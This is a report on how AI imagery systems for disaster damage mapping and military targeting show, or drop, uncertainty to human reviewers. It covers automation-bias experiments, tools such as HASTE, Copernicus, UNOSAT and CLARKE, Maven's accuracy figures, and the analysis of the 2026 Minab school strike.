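| 12 images the AI got right | 52% right | 77% right |
| 3 images the AI got wrong | 57% right | 27% right |

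The AI improved the overall result because it was usually right. But its confidence in two of its three errors was 82% and 94%, within the range for its correct answers. The third error had the lowest confidence of all 15 images, 64%, but a warning to look again is of little use when the reviewer finds the same wrong answer convincing. Only 12% of people had classified that image correctly alone, and only 4% did so with the AI.

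In a test of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues did not improve performance when people were alert, and that tired people became more confident in their false alarms.

### Too many warnings

Warning fatigue is when people stop responding to alerts because so many have been false. Earlier research reviewed by Matzen and colleagues found that people are less willing to act on alerts from a system prone to false alarms than from one prone to misses. In one experiment, where people also had a tracking task, frequent false alarms made them slower and more error-prone even when the alerts were right.

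The workload can be large when damage is rare. In the earlier example of a city with 2% of its buildings damaged, the model marked 6,500 buildings, 4,900 of them wrongly. At 30 seconds per building, a reviewer would spend about 54 hours checking them, including 41 hours on false alarms.

Gastelum and colleagues still recommend accepting more false alarms to avoid misses in nuclear inspections, because people can dismiss a wrong box more easily than find an unmarked target. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) report that developers of systems that detect mines in sonar images make the same choice, but warn that many false alarms may reduce trust and use. The advice suits a team with time to check each mark, but it is riskier in targeting, where a hurried reviewer may accept a false alarm.

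### Numbers, colours, words and checks

No way of displaying confidence is clearly best. The radar analysts did about as well with numbers as with shapes, but the numbers fell into only three bands, so the experiment can't show whether people would read too much into a figure such as 87.3%. Such a figure looks like a measured error rate even if nobody has checked the model's calibration in that town. Rough bands avoid implying that much precision.

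Colour is quick to read but can be ambiguous on a damage map. Fading doubtful buildings towards white would mislead readers of a map like the one for Rolling Fork, where white meant no damage. Experiments also often combine several cues. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used a percentage together with a pointer on a coloured bar, so its design can't separate the effect of the number from that of the colour.

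A warning in words can include the reason for doubt, for example that the image is old or the roofs are unfamiliar. The sentences in the aircraft experiments described the adviser only in general terms. A simulation by Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, is closer to satellite work. Twelve people monitored software that reported troop movements while they did a second task. Two new results appeared every 30 seconds, and people saw a statement of the software's confidence only if they opened a result for review. Rindfuss and colleagues used the simulation to predict trust from signals such as heart activity and eye movements, not to test whether the statement improved decisions.

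A second reviewer helps most when they haven't seen the model's answer. If two reviewers each accept 20% of the model's errors, independently of each other, both will accept only 4%. If both rely on the box the model drew, the share that both accept could stay close to 20%.

Asking for the person's answer first has a similar purpose, but participants in the drone-strike experiments answered first and still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. Recording the first answer still lets a supervisor see how often the machine changes people's minds. However, after long use of the software, even a first answer may not be independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

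Forced checks require people to think deliberately before they can accept the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such checks reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task, and they suggest trying them in life-or-death decisions. Matzen and colleagues found that people caught more of the targets the model had missed when instructions stressed the importance of correctly classifying images without targets. A comparable rule for damage maps would require reviewers to examine some unmarked streets before approving a map.

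### Whether better displays are enough

On an optimistic reading, people can learn when to rely on a machine if its confidence values are meaningful. Radar analysts and cadets both responded to information about reliability, and random confidence values did more harm than informative ones. More explanation need not slow people down. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people reached correct decisions faster with highly transparent advice than with less transparent advice (13.5 seconds versus 18) and reported a slightly lower workload.

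On a pessimistic reading, displays of uncertainty change little when people are busy or have reasons to approve the result. Kahn and colleagues point out that military procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, which would cause errors even if no individual was biased. A reviewer who must clear hundreds of results in a shift may also lack the time to act on a warning. None of these experiments tested people working under a quota or with a commander waiting for approval.

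The evidence supports using the model's confidence to direct reviewers' attention when that confidence is informative, but not assuming, as the previous section's example did, that reviewers will catch every error they see. If they caught only 70%, the share of all errors corrected would fall from 60% to 42% in the home region and from 20% to 14% in the new region. The 70% is illustrative, though participants in the letter search found fewer than 70% of the targets the model had failed to mark.

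None of these experiments tested emergency managers using a damage map that showed uncertainty. Most participants were lay people who worked for minutes, with little at stake. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade, and the people searching for letters earned two dollars. Participants in the drone simulation knew that nobody would die, although they were more reluctant to reverse a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, which suggests they took the task seriously.

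Real stakes could make analysts more careful, or more willing to follow a machine they could partly blame for mistakes. Analysts can also ask for another image or consult a colleague who knows the area, which most of these tasks didn't allow. But they may work with the same software for months without learning which of their decisions were wrong. Any warning in these experiments was also available to the participant, unlike the analysts' note about the Minab site.

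## What analysts are shown in working systems

In the experiments, researchers made sure that every participant could see the warning, but users of working systems may not get one. Some systems do not measure how uncertain each result is, and others calculate this but remove it before the map reaches the user. Creating a measure takes research, while passing on an existing one may take only an extra column in a data file. Among the systems that do show uncertainty, some mark individual buildings and others put one general notice on the whole map.

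### HASTE

Microsoft built HASTE for analysts who don't write code. As in Rolling Fork, the analyst marks examples by hand on the new image, and HASTE trains a fresh model on that one scene. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two, according to Robinson and colleagues, so an analyst can fit several rounds into the first day. An analyst who sees false alarms can also outline a large area that is plainly undamaged. HASTE then penalises the model during training for any probability of damage it assigns there.

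HASTE gives users a map showing the share of each building that is damaged, and lets them swipe between images from before and after the disaster. Anyone who doubts a result can therefore check the building in the images. HASTE marks buildings under cloud as unknown.

The map doesn't show the model's confidence. The model calculates a probability for every class at every pixel, but HASTE keeps only the most likely class before calculating the damage share. If the model classifies 60 of the 100 pixels in each of two houses as damaged, both houses get a damage share of 60%, even if it gave those pixels a 51% probability of damage in one house and 99% in the other.

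HASTE also calculates the damage share within 10 m and 20 m of each outline. If a house has no damage inside its outline but a lot just outside, its rubble may have fallen outwards, its outline may be in the wrong place, or it may stand next to a ruin. Reviewers could find such houses by comparing the three shares.

A second method needs no new image model. A pretrained network turns each building into a list of numbers, the analyst labels a few buildings by clicking on them, and a simple classifier scores the rest within seconds. On xBD, the best pretrained networks reached a ranking score of 0.84 (0.5 is random guessing) with 1% of the labels, or a few dozen buildings per disaster. HASTE's default network, which is faster and needs less computing power, reached only 0.70. An analyst who keeps the default may therefore get a noticeably worse map that looks the same on screen.

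What can reveal this is HASTE's validation report. The analyst labels a sample of buildings by eye, and the report gives the map's precision and recall on that sample, along with an estimate of the total number of damaged buildings and a 95% confidence interval. In its simplest form, the margin of error for a share estimated from a random sample is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

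Here p is the share of the sample that is damaged, n is the sample size and N is the number of buildings in the area. If an analyst checks 200 of 1,000 buildings and finds 100 damaged, the estimate is 500 damaged buildings, give or take about 62.

For Black River in Jamaica, the report estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, with an interval from 26,000 to 37,000. The interval shows the uncertainty far better than a single number would, but it leaves out damage that is invisible from above. The estimate was 62% of the buildings large enough to assess, which implies about 50,000 such buildings. Only 45,000 outlines in the scenes were free of cloud, so the estimate seems to include some buildings hidden by cloud.

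Results varied a good deal between responses:

| Place | Disaster | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork, United States | Tornado, 2023 | 80% | 86% |
| Lahaina, United States | Wildfire, 2023 | 99% | 96% |
| Black River, Jamaica | Hurricane, 2025 | 96% | 82% |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica | Hurricane, 2025 | 86% | 71% |
| St. Elizabeth, Jamaica (aerial images) | Hurricane, 2025 | 76% | 91% |
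| Toamasina, Madagascar (February) | Cyclone, 2026 | 97% | 79% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar (March) | Cyclone, 2026 | 83% | 87% |

Only the Rolling Fork figures come from ground inspections. With the same workflow, one in 25 marked buildings was a false alarm in Lahaina and more than one in four in Montego Bay, which is a good reason to check every new map.

A user could misread the changes between the two Toamasina maps. Many buildings marked as damaged on the first map were marked as undamaged on the second, six weeks later. Robinson and colleagues list repair, cleanup, changed visibility and disagreement between the two models as possible reasons. The reviewers judged about a fifth of the buildings marked as damaged in February to be false alarms, and those could seem to recover without any repair.

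Gholami, Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier model, which Microsoft developed with the Netherlands Red Cross, in *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery*. Its web viewer showed one of four damage levels next to the before and after images, with no measure of uncertainty. They argued that in an emergency automation is useful mainly for its speed rather than its accuracy, and their model ran more than 50 times as fast as the slowest first-placed xView2 entry. But because the viewer didn't show where the model was likely to be wrong, users had to do all the checking themselves, with little time to do it.

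After the Turkish earthquakes of February 2023, the Microsoft team worked with the national disaster agency to map damage in four cities, using images taken in the first three days. It estimated that 3,800 buildings were damaged. Google also mapped the disaster, and the two maps' agreement on health facilities had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. That low agreement would have warned an agency to be careful with the results, but the agency could have seen it only by comparing the two maps.

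### Maps that people draw

Experts still make most Copernicus damage maps by eye, a method Cioppa and colleagues describe as slow, costly and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once. In slides from June 2026, the Copernicus Emergency Management Service (2026) said it was still "investigating the potential of AI" for building damage after earthquakes and storms. Its wildfire work looks further along. Software outlines burnt land in 7 to 12 seconds, compared with two to three minutes for a person, though the Service calls the output an intermediate result.

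Users receive ready-to-print maps and a package of map data, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020). The main sign of doubt about a single building is the damage level "possibly damaged". In *The 2023 COPERNICUS Emergency Management Service On-Demand Mapping Earthquake Workshop* (Ceccato, Pekel and colleagues, 2024), one mapmaker explained that ordinary satellite images are sharp enough to identify destroyed buildings, but that judging a possibly damaged building with confidence takes pixels of 30 cm or less. In Croatia, aerial photographs removed much of the guesswork that a 70 cm satellite image had required.

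When an image was taken matters as much as how sharp it is. After the 2020 Zagreb earthquake, one roof looked badly damaged in a drone picture. A satellite image taken three days later gave a different impression, because people had already cleared the debris and made repairs. An analyst who had only the satellite image would have had no reason to doubt it.

UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Risk and Recovery Mapping* reports an estimated accuracy of "85% or better" for a Copernicus damage map of Zagreb. The reason given is that people identified recognisable objects in very sharp images, so the estimate seems to be based on the method rather than on a count of errors. Even if the estimate is right, a single figure for the whole city doesn't help a user decide which buildings to inspect again.

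Analysts sometimes learn of a possible error from outside sources. When an earthquake struck Indonesia in November 2022, Copernicus delivered its map on time despite cloud and haze, but the media then reported damage that the map did not show. When the mapmakers re-examined the area, a radar map of lost coherence helped them identify a new district to study, though it couldn't show how severe the damage was.

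The workshop's participants knew that satellite maps underestimate earthquake damage, but they left open whether to multiply the counts by a correction factor. They agreed that mapmakers would warn users about expected limits before starting work and illustrate any problems they found once the image arrived. They also agreed that, for large disasters, the service would consider publishing results in stages, clearly distinguishing areas under study from areas nobody had looked at yet, because users could otherwise mistake a blank district for an undamaged one.

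Better warnings would not have solved every problem in Turkey, where the disaster agency had access to Copernicus maps but too few trained people to use them. Ceccato and colleagues also report recent delays of 44 to 92 hours in delivering Copernicus products, by which time many urgent decisions have been made.

Information about doubt can also disappear when one organisation copies another's results. *Copernicus Emergency Management Service* (2026), a technical guide from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), explains how to bring Copernicus results into a shared disaster database. The guide labels the maps as "human_interpreted" and puts the sensor and time of each image in a separate record linked to the map. Each damage count also has its own record, with a category, a value, a unit and an estimate type, but the guide lists no field there for a margin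 of error. A user who downloads only the counts gets a number such as 48,253 buildings affected, and has to follow two links to learn how old the image was.

Copernicus sometimes reissues a map to fix an error, but its data service offers only the latest version. Anyone who saved the first version won't learn of the correction unless they check again.

### Confidence fields at UNOSAT

The data behind UNOSAT's maps can record more about uncertainty than the maps show. The Sudan data for 19 April 2023 has fields for the damage level, the satellite, the image date and the analyst's confidence, with grades such as "very high", "medium" and "uncertain". Another field records whether anyone has checked the result on the ground and whether it was correct. One damaged point can have assessments from six dates, each with its own confidence grade.

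This is close to what the earlier evidence supports. An investigator could pick out the points graded "uncertain" and ask for sharper images, or exclude every point with an image more than a week old. The design depends on analysts filling in the fields.

On the map, colour depends only on the damage level. Destroyed buildings are red, severe damage is orange, moderate damage is yellow and possible damage is pale grey. A destroyed building that the analyst graded "uncertain" would be the same red as one graded "very high", so readers can't tell them apart without opening the data behind the map. Possible damage most needs a second look, but the pale grey makes it the easiest to overlook.

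UNOSAT now uses building outlines made by AI. Ceccato and colleagues report that UNOSAT found discrepancies between these outlines and the buildings its own analysts counted, and now combines the two. An error in the number of outlines changes the share of buildings damaged, even if analysts mark every damaged building correctly. If they find 500 damaged buildings, the share is 10% with 5,000 outlines and 12.5% with 4,000.

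The meaning of a damage level can also depend on the event. The International Working Group on Satellite-Based Emergency Mapping's *Building Damage Assessment* guidelines note that UNOSAT had introduced a choice between "damaged" and "no damage", mainly for natural disasters, while it used several levels in complex emergencies such as wars. A person who moves from flood maps to war maps has to learn that "damaged", which could cover anything from a missing roof to a collapsed building, now has a narrower meaning.

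### Notices that cover a whole map

Most public damage maps carry a general caveat. *Damage Density Analysis from UNOSAT*, published by MIMU, the information unit that serves aid agencies in Myanmar, presents its results for the March 2025 earthquake as preliminary and not yet validated in the field, and passes on UNOSAT's request for feedback from the ground. It also counts uncertain cases separately, with 4,764 structures destroyed or damaged and 4,369 potentially damaged. Counting the potentially damaged structures as damaged would almost double the overall total, but would raise the total within the city of Mandalay by only about half. An agency could therefore tell from the counts alone that the uncertainty was greater outside the city.

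By contrast, UNOSAT (2023) gave a single total of 2,090 "damaged/potentially damaged" structures for three Syrian governorates after the February 2023 earthquake. The wording is just as careful, but readers can't tell what share of the structures were only potentially damaged.

UN-Habitat's *Satellite Damage Assessments* goes further for its 2019 maps of Yemen. It warns that actual damage could be three to eight times what the maps show, because satellites mostly reveal damage to roofs. It recommends using the maps to compare cities and neighbourhoods, which is sound only if they miss a similar share of the damage everywhere. If one city has 2,000 marked buildings and three times as many damaged, and another has 1,000 marked buildings and eight times as many damaged, the true totals are 6,000 and 8,000, and the map ranks the cities in the wrong order.

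For Gaza, the World Bank's *Damage to Buildings and Infrastructure* shows a damage value between 0 and 1 on an interactive map. A higher value means more damage, so the value, like HASTE's damage share, is not a probability. A notice says the estimates are preliminary and not yet verified through field surveys or satellite imagery. The World Bank's *Estimating Damage to Buildings and Infrastructure* calls its radar analysis experimental and warns of false positives and negatives.

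These notices are accurate and protect the publisher, but they are of limited use to someone deciding where to send a team, because the same wording covers obvious ruins and shadows that may not be damage at all. People also learn to skip a notice that appears on every map.

### Open radar dashboards

*Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) presents public dashboards for Ukraine and Gaza, where anyone can get an estimate of the damaged buildings in an area. The method compares a year of radar images from before the war with two months of images from after the chosen date. For each pixel it calculates:

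t = change in the average echo ÷ the change that ordinary variation would produce

A pixel at an airport, where things move constantly, varies a lot, so it needs a large change to reach a high t. For each pixel, the method calculates four values of t, one for each combination of two satellite flight directions and two polarisations, and keeps the largest. It then averages the largest values over each building's outline and marks the building if the average passes a threshold.

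The paper misleadingly calls the resulting layer a "damage probability" map, though t is not a probability and can be far greater than 1. It also suggests choosing the threshold by statistical significance, for example at the 99% level. As with the p-values described earlier, this doesn't mean that damage is 99% certain. Because the method keeps the largest of four values, chance alone could push up to 4% of unchanged pixels past the threshold, rather than 1%. In the published test for Kharkiv, where fewer than 1% of buildings were damaged, only a quarter of the marked buildings were damaged.

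Unlike most damage maps, the dashboards include geolocated videos and photographs from social media, so a user can compare a marked building with evidence from the ground. This helps most where people were there to film, and much less in an emptied village. For journalists, who were among the first users, it is probably more useful than a better formula for detecting damage. *The Economist* used the method to estimate damage across Ukraine in the first year of the full-scale invasion.

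The threshold slider on the other Ukrainian tool shows users how much a total depends on the cut-off, but it also lets them choose the total they prefer.

### A drone system with a human reviewer

CLARKE, a system developed by a team at Texas A&M University, analyzes drone images, which are far sharper than satellite images and therefore easier to assess. It is still a useful comparison because its developers documented each step between the image and the emergency manager. In 2024 they used it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, where it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time. Team members inspected every result by hand before delivering it.

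The inspection was necessary because building outlines and other map data often did not line up with the drone images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* reports that this misalignment reduced the model's performance by at least 39.1% until people corrected it. The loss had been much smaller in development tests on four disasters kept out of training, where the model's macro-F1 was 0.554 with corrected outlines and 0.524 with uncorrected ones, a drop of about 5%.

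The developers trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies on the system's limits and the direction in which it tends to err. The practitioners showed little interest in accuracy and asked only one question about how the developers had evaluated the model. They mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit the software and forms they already used. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven said maybe, and one said no.

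Emergency managers can't use an F1 score to decide whether to send a crew down a particular road, so they may disregard it and still care about errors. The developers concluded that the field needs measures closer to users' concerns, such as the speed and quality of decisions. Managers who disregard F1 scores may also ignore a confidence score if its format is unfamiliar.

*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in May 2026 in which teams in Florida and Missouri flew drones over undisturbed sites and sent in their pictures. A data manager ran CLARKE, checked the output and passed it to the emergency managers as map files, pictures or spreadsheets. The drone crews, the data manager and the emergency managers seldom had direct contact. If a faulty product got past the data manager, the person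 using it would not know it was faulty.

This time the building outlines needed no realignment by hand, though one was wrong and covered a large apartment complex with a single shape. CLARKE had a micro-F1 of 0.834 on 320 buildings, which means it labelled about 83% of them correctly, since each building had one label. Only 31 of the buildings had any damage, so labelling them all as undamaged could have scored about 0.90. The result therefore only weakly supports the conclusion that the building part of the system is mature, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was a poor test of the model on real disaster damage.

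CLARKE labelled a long factory building and several buildings in shadow "un-classified", although they had no obvious damage. These count as mistakes in the score like any other, but they are much safer than labelling a ruin "no damage", because a reviewer is more likely to check a building marked "un-classified".

The part of CLARKE that assesses roads marked 35% of the total road length as damaged, when the true share was about 5%. On one site it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Misaligned road lines seem to have been the main cause, along with shadows, trees and dark tarmac. Anyone who knew that no disaster had happened could see that this was wrong. After a real hurricane, a map with the same errors might have looked believable, and relief convoys might have taken long detours because of it.

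CLARKE doesn't show users how uncertain its results are. Its network must produce raw scores, as HASTE's does, but automatic uncertainty flags remain future work, so a human reviewer has to flag errors. Manzini and colleagues insist that this reviewer needs skill in machine learning, and that releasing results without such a check might count as negligent misrepresentation in law. Uploading the images took about an hour, while the analysis took three and a half minutes, so the developers want drone teams to avoid the upload by running the software in the field. A skilled reviewer may not be available there.

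### Likelihood and confidence in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies have a common standard for stating uncertainty in written assessments, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its 2015 version ties words to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
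| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from the analyst's confidence, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. To avoid confusion, analysts may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The directive also asks them to explain the causes of uncertainty, including how current the information is.

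Damage maps and detection software rarely make this distinction. Suppose a model gives a building a score of 0.9 as a military depot, but the image is two years old. An analyst following the directive might write that the building is likely a depot, but that confidence in this judgement is low because nobody has seen the site since. The score doesn't necessarily mean "very likely", since the model may be overconfident or depots may be rare in the area. It also doesn't show that confidence is low, which is the kind of information that was missing in the Minab case.

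The directive governs written analysis, so it doesn't determine what appears next to a box on a targeting screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, has taken two steps that deal more directly with the software. In 2024 it announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models for imagery, and it has since begun to label intelligence products that machines make. Accreditation assesses a model in general, so it can rule out a bad model but can't alert analysts when a good one is processing an image with snow, camouflage or an unfamiliar kind of truck. Readers who see the label know to be careful, but they can't tell from it which findings need the care.

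Neither step establishes whether Maven's users see a score, a colour, an image date or only a box when the software reports a detection. They may see some measure of uncertainty, but a system for choosing targets does not necessarily show more than a map for aid workers does.

The table compares what each system gives its users. "Dropped" means the software calculates a measure of uncertainty but does not include it on the map.

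| System | What the user receives | Doubt about a single result | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork map, 2023 | Damage share for each building, from white to red | Dropped | Red Cross staff on the ground, after delivery |
| HASTE | Damage share, images, cloud flag, and an error range for the total | Pixel probabilities dropped; cloud shown, and in Venezuela disagreement between scenes | The analyst, who reviews the map and labels a sample |
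| Copernicus | Damage level, printed maps, map data, and image source and time | Shown as "possibly damaged" | Expert interpreters, who make the map |
| UNOSAT, Sudan 2023 | Damage level, with data fields for satellite, image date and field checks | Field for confidence in the data, but not in the map's colours | Analysts, who make the map |
| UNOSAT, Myanmar 2025 | Damage density, two separate counts and a notice | Shown as "potentially damaged" | Analysts; people on the ground invited to respond after release |
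| World Bank, Gaza | Damage value from 0 to 1 and a notice | Not given | Check against sharper images planned after release |
| Radar dashboards, Ukraine and Gaza | Estimated damage in a chosen area, with located footage | Strength of change, easily mistaken for a probability | Users, where footage exists |
| CLARKE (drones) | Damage level as a map, picture or spreadsheet | No measure yet | A skilled reviewer, before delivery |
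| Maven | Not established | Not established | Not established |

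## Targeting and documented misidentifications

Researchers can often repeat published tests of damage maps because the images and labels are public. Armed forces keep most of their images, labels and test results secret, so outsiders have to judge targeting software from a few old accuracy figures and a small number of strikes that went wrong. Any such strike may have gone wrong because a model misread an image, a person misread it, or a record was out of date.

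News reports often use the name Maven for two kinds of software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) distinguishes vision models, which detect objects in images and video, from the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text and helps staff plan strikes. A vision model errs by mislabelling an image. The Maven Smart System can also pass on a wrong database entry without analysing any image.

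### How images enter a target file

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for updating its entry, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence to decide what a site is. Planners may then use the entry for years without looking at a new image, and a US defence official told the Post that changes on the ground can go unnoticed or unrecorded.

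Before a strike, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a further review in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who notice something odd commonly ask for a computer vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Because the software looks for changes only after a person has become suspicious, it offers little protection against a change that nobody has noticed.

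The Maven Smart System helps plan strikes and assess their results. Before the 2026 war with Iran, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Post's sources.

Software can also search new images for targets that aren't on any list. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The software was right, but its task was to find a familiar kind of object on an army base. Albergotti's sources say that the US military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets like this one, and less for buildings already on a list.

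### Published accuracy figures

Maven began with surveillance video rather than satellite images, as Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* explains. Its first working product recognised objects in video from ScanEagle drones, and the team sent it to the Middle East in December 2017. After a week of combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

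The journalist Katrina Manson gives much lower figures in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article citing the book, reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Both sets of figures could be right, because damage models also do much worse in places they were not trained on.

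In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. These figures come from The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, which cites Bloomberg. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 84% and 60%, but for "objects" in general. The tests used several types of imagery, so the percentages don't measure accuracy on satellite images alone.

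The figures also leave out false alarms. In the invented example below, an area contains 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are tanks. The first row uses the published percentages, and the other rows show precision at two assumed false alarm rates.

| Invented example | Software | Software in snow | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 42 |
| Precision if 1% of other vehicles are wrongly marked | 23% | 13% | 30% |
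| Precision if 0.1% are wrongly marked | 75% | 60% | 81% |

The false alarm rate affects precision far more than the difference between 60% and 84% does. Software that finds fewer tanks than soldiers do could put either fewer civilian vehicles at risk or many more, and the published comparison doesn't show which.

Vision models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a new test might give very different results than these. As quoted in Bot Mutiny, Palantir's reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026 calls Maven's technology "superior" but gives no error rate.

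A US Air Force test shows that confidence scores can be misleading in targeting. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its first data showed a single missile from an oblique angle. It then received another sensor's data, showing several missiles from nearly overhead, a view that either a satellite or an aircraft could provide. On this data it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence results would have missed most of the mistakes.

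### The school in Minab

The gravest documented case involves a building that analysts could identify correctly from satellite images. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images and later reporting show how the site changed:

| Date | What happened |
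|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school building and the base in one compound |
| 2015–2016 | Walls and separate entrances appear |
| 2017 | Images show an outdoor play area |
| About 2019 | A US analyst identifies the building as a school |
| 2022–2023 | New walls separate a clinic from the base |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school and the clinic |

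Several organisations independently dated the school's wall. Amnesty International dated it to between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), and the Post's analysis dated it to about 2015. The December image comes from CNN's report, which KSL published as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

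The strike came on the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, when parents were on their way to collect their children. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 teachers died, KSL reports. The monitoring group Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

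The missiles probably hit the buildings that planners had chosen rather than going astray. Commercial satellite images in the NPR report *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (WBHM) show precise hits on almost all the buildings in the compound. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who use radar to map damage in Gaza, agreed that the marks looked like detonation sites. The strike on the clinic suggests that the school was not the only outdated entry, but the clinic's wall was much newer than the school's, and no published account explains why the missiles hit the clinic.

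US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, calculated the target coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to CNN's sources on the preliminary inquiry. The Post's sources gave differing accounts of the record. One said that the record identified the building as a factory and that the building was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area. A third described initial confusion about why the building was on the list.

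The correct information existed elsewhere in the US government. An official told the AP that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets did not know about it. According to CNN, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a separate surveillance tool detected the changes but never passed them to the target database. The two accounts may describe the same finding.

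A second safeguard had weakened. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told the AP that staff knew the lists were out of date, and that work on updating them stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-check old intelligence, that officials repeatedly bypassed them for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike. If they are right, the system flagged a possible error to people who could have acted on it, and those people went ahead. The New Arab also reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

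An alert based on age is easy to dismiss, because most old entries may still be correct. If 500 of 1,000 planned targets have old entries and five of those are wrong, 99% of the alerts are false alarms. But checking all 500 against a recent image, at half an hour each, would take 250 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for 31 analysts. The real numbers are secret, and a difficult site could take far longer than half an hour. At Minab, however, an image from two months earlier showed what seemed to be children at play.

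### People, software and speed

Many critics blamed AI soon after the strike, but Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance, and had probably been on a list that US staff had built over decades. A former senior defence official made a similar point to the Post and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was responsible.

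Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it could have compared old and new images or found the school online. Software could probably have detected the new walls and entrances, but such changes have many possible explanations, and someone would still have had to work out that the building was now a school. The sources also did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer vision check. The argument shows how software could have prevented the error, but not whether the software in use contributed to it.

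The case against the software rests mainly on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the inquiry described a misclassified site and compressed timelines, as well as the outdated intelligence and heavy reliance on AI mentioned earlier.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports more of Bloomberg's findings. Military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which would be a case of automation bias. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked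 partly to staff cuts.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that people might be unable to keep up. Three people familiar with US procedures told the Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again, given the operation's speed and scale.

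The two explanations are compatible. A person can misclassify a building or fail to update its entry, and software can then move the mistake through planning so quickly that nobody catches it. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but that person may have relied on Maven's recommendation.

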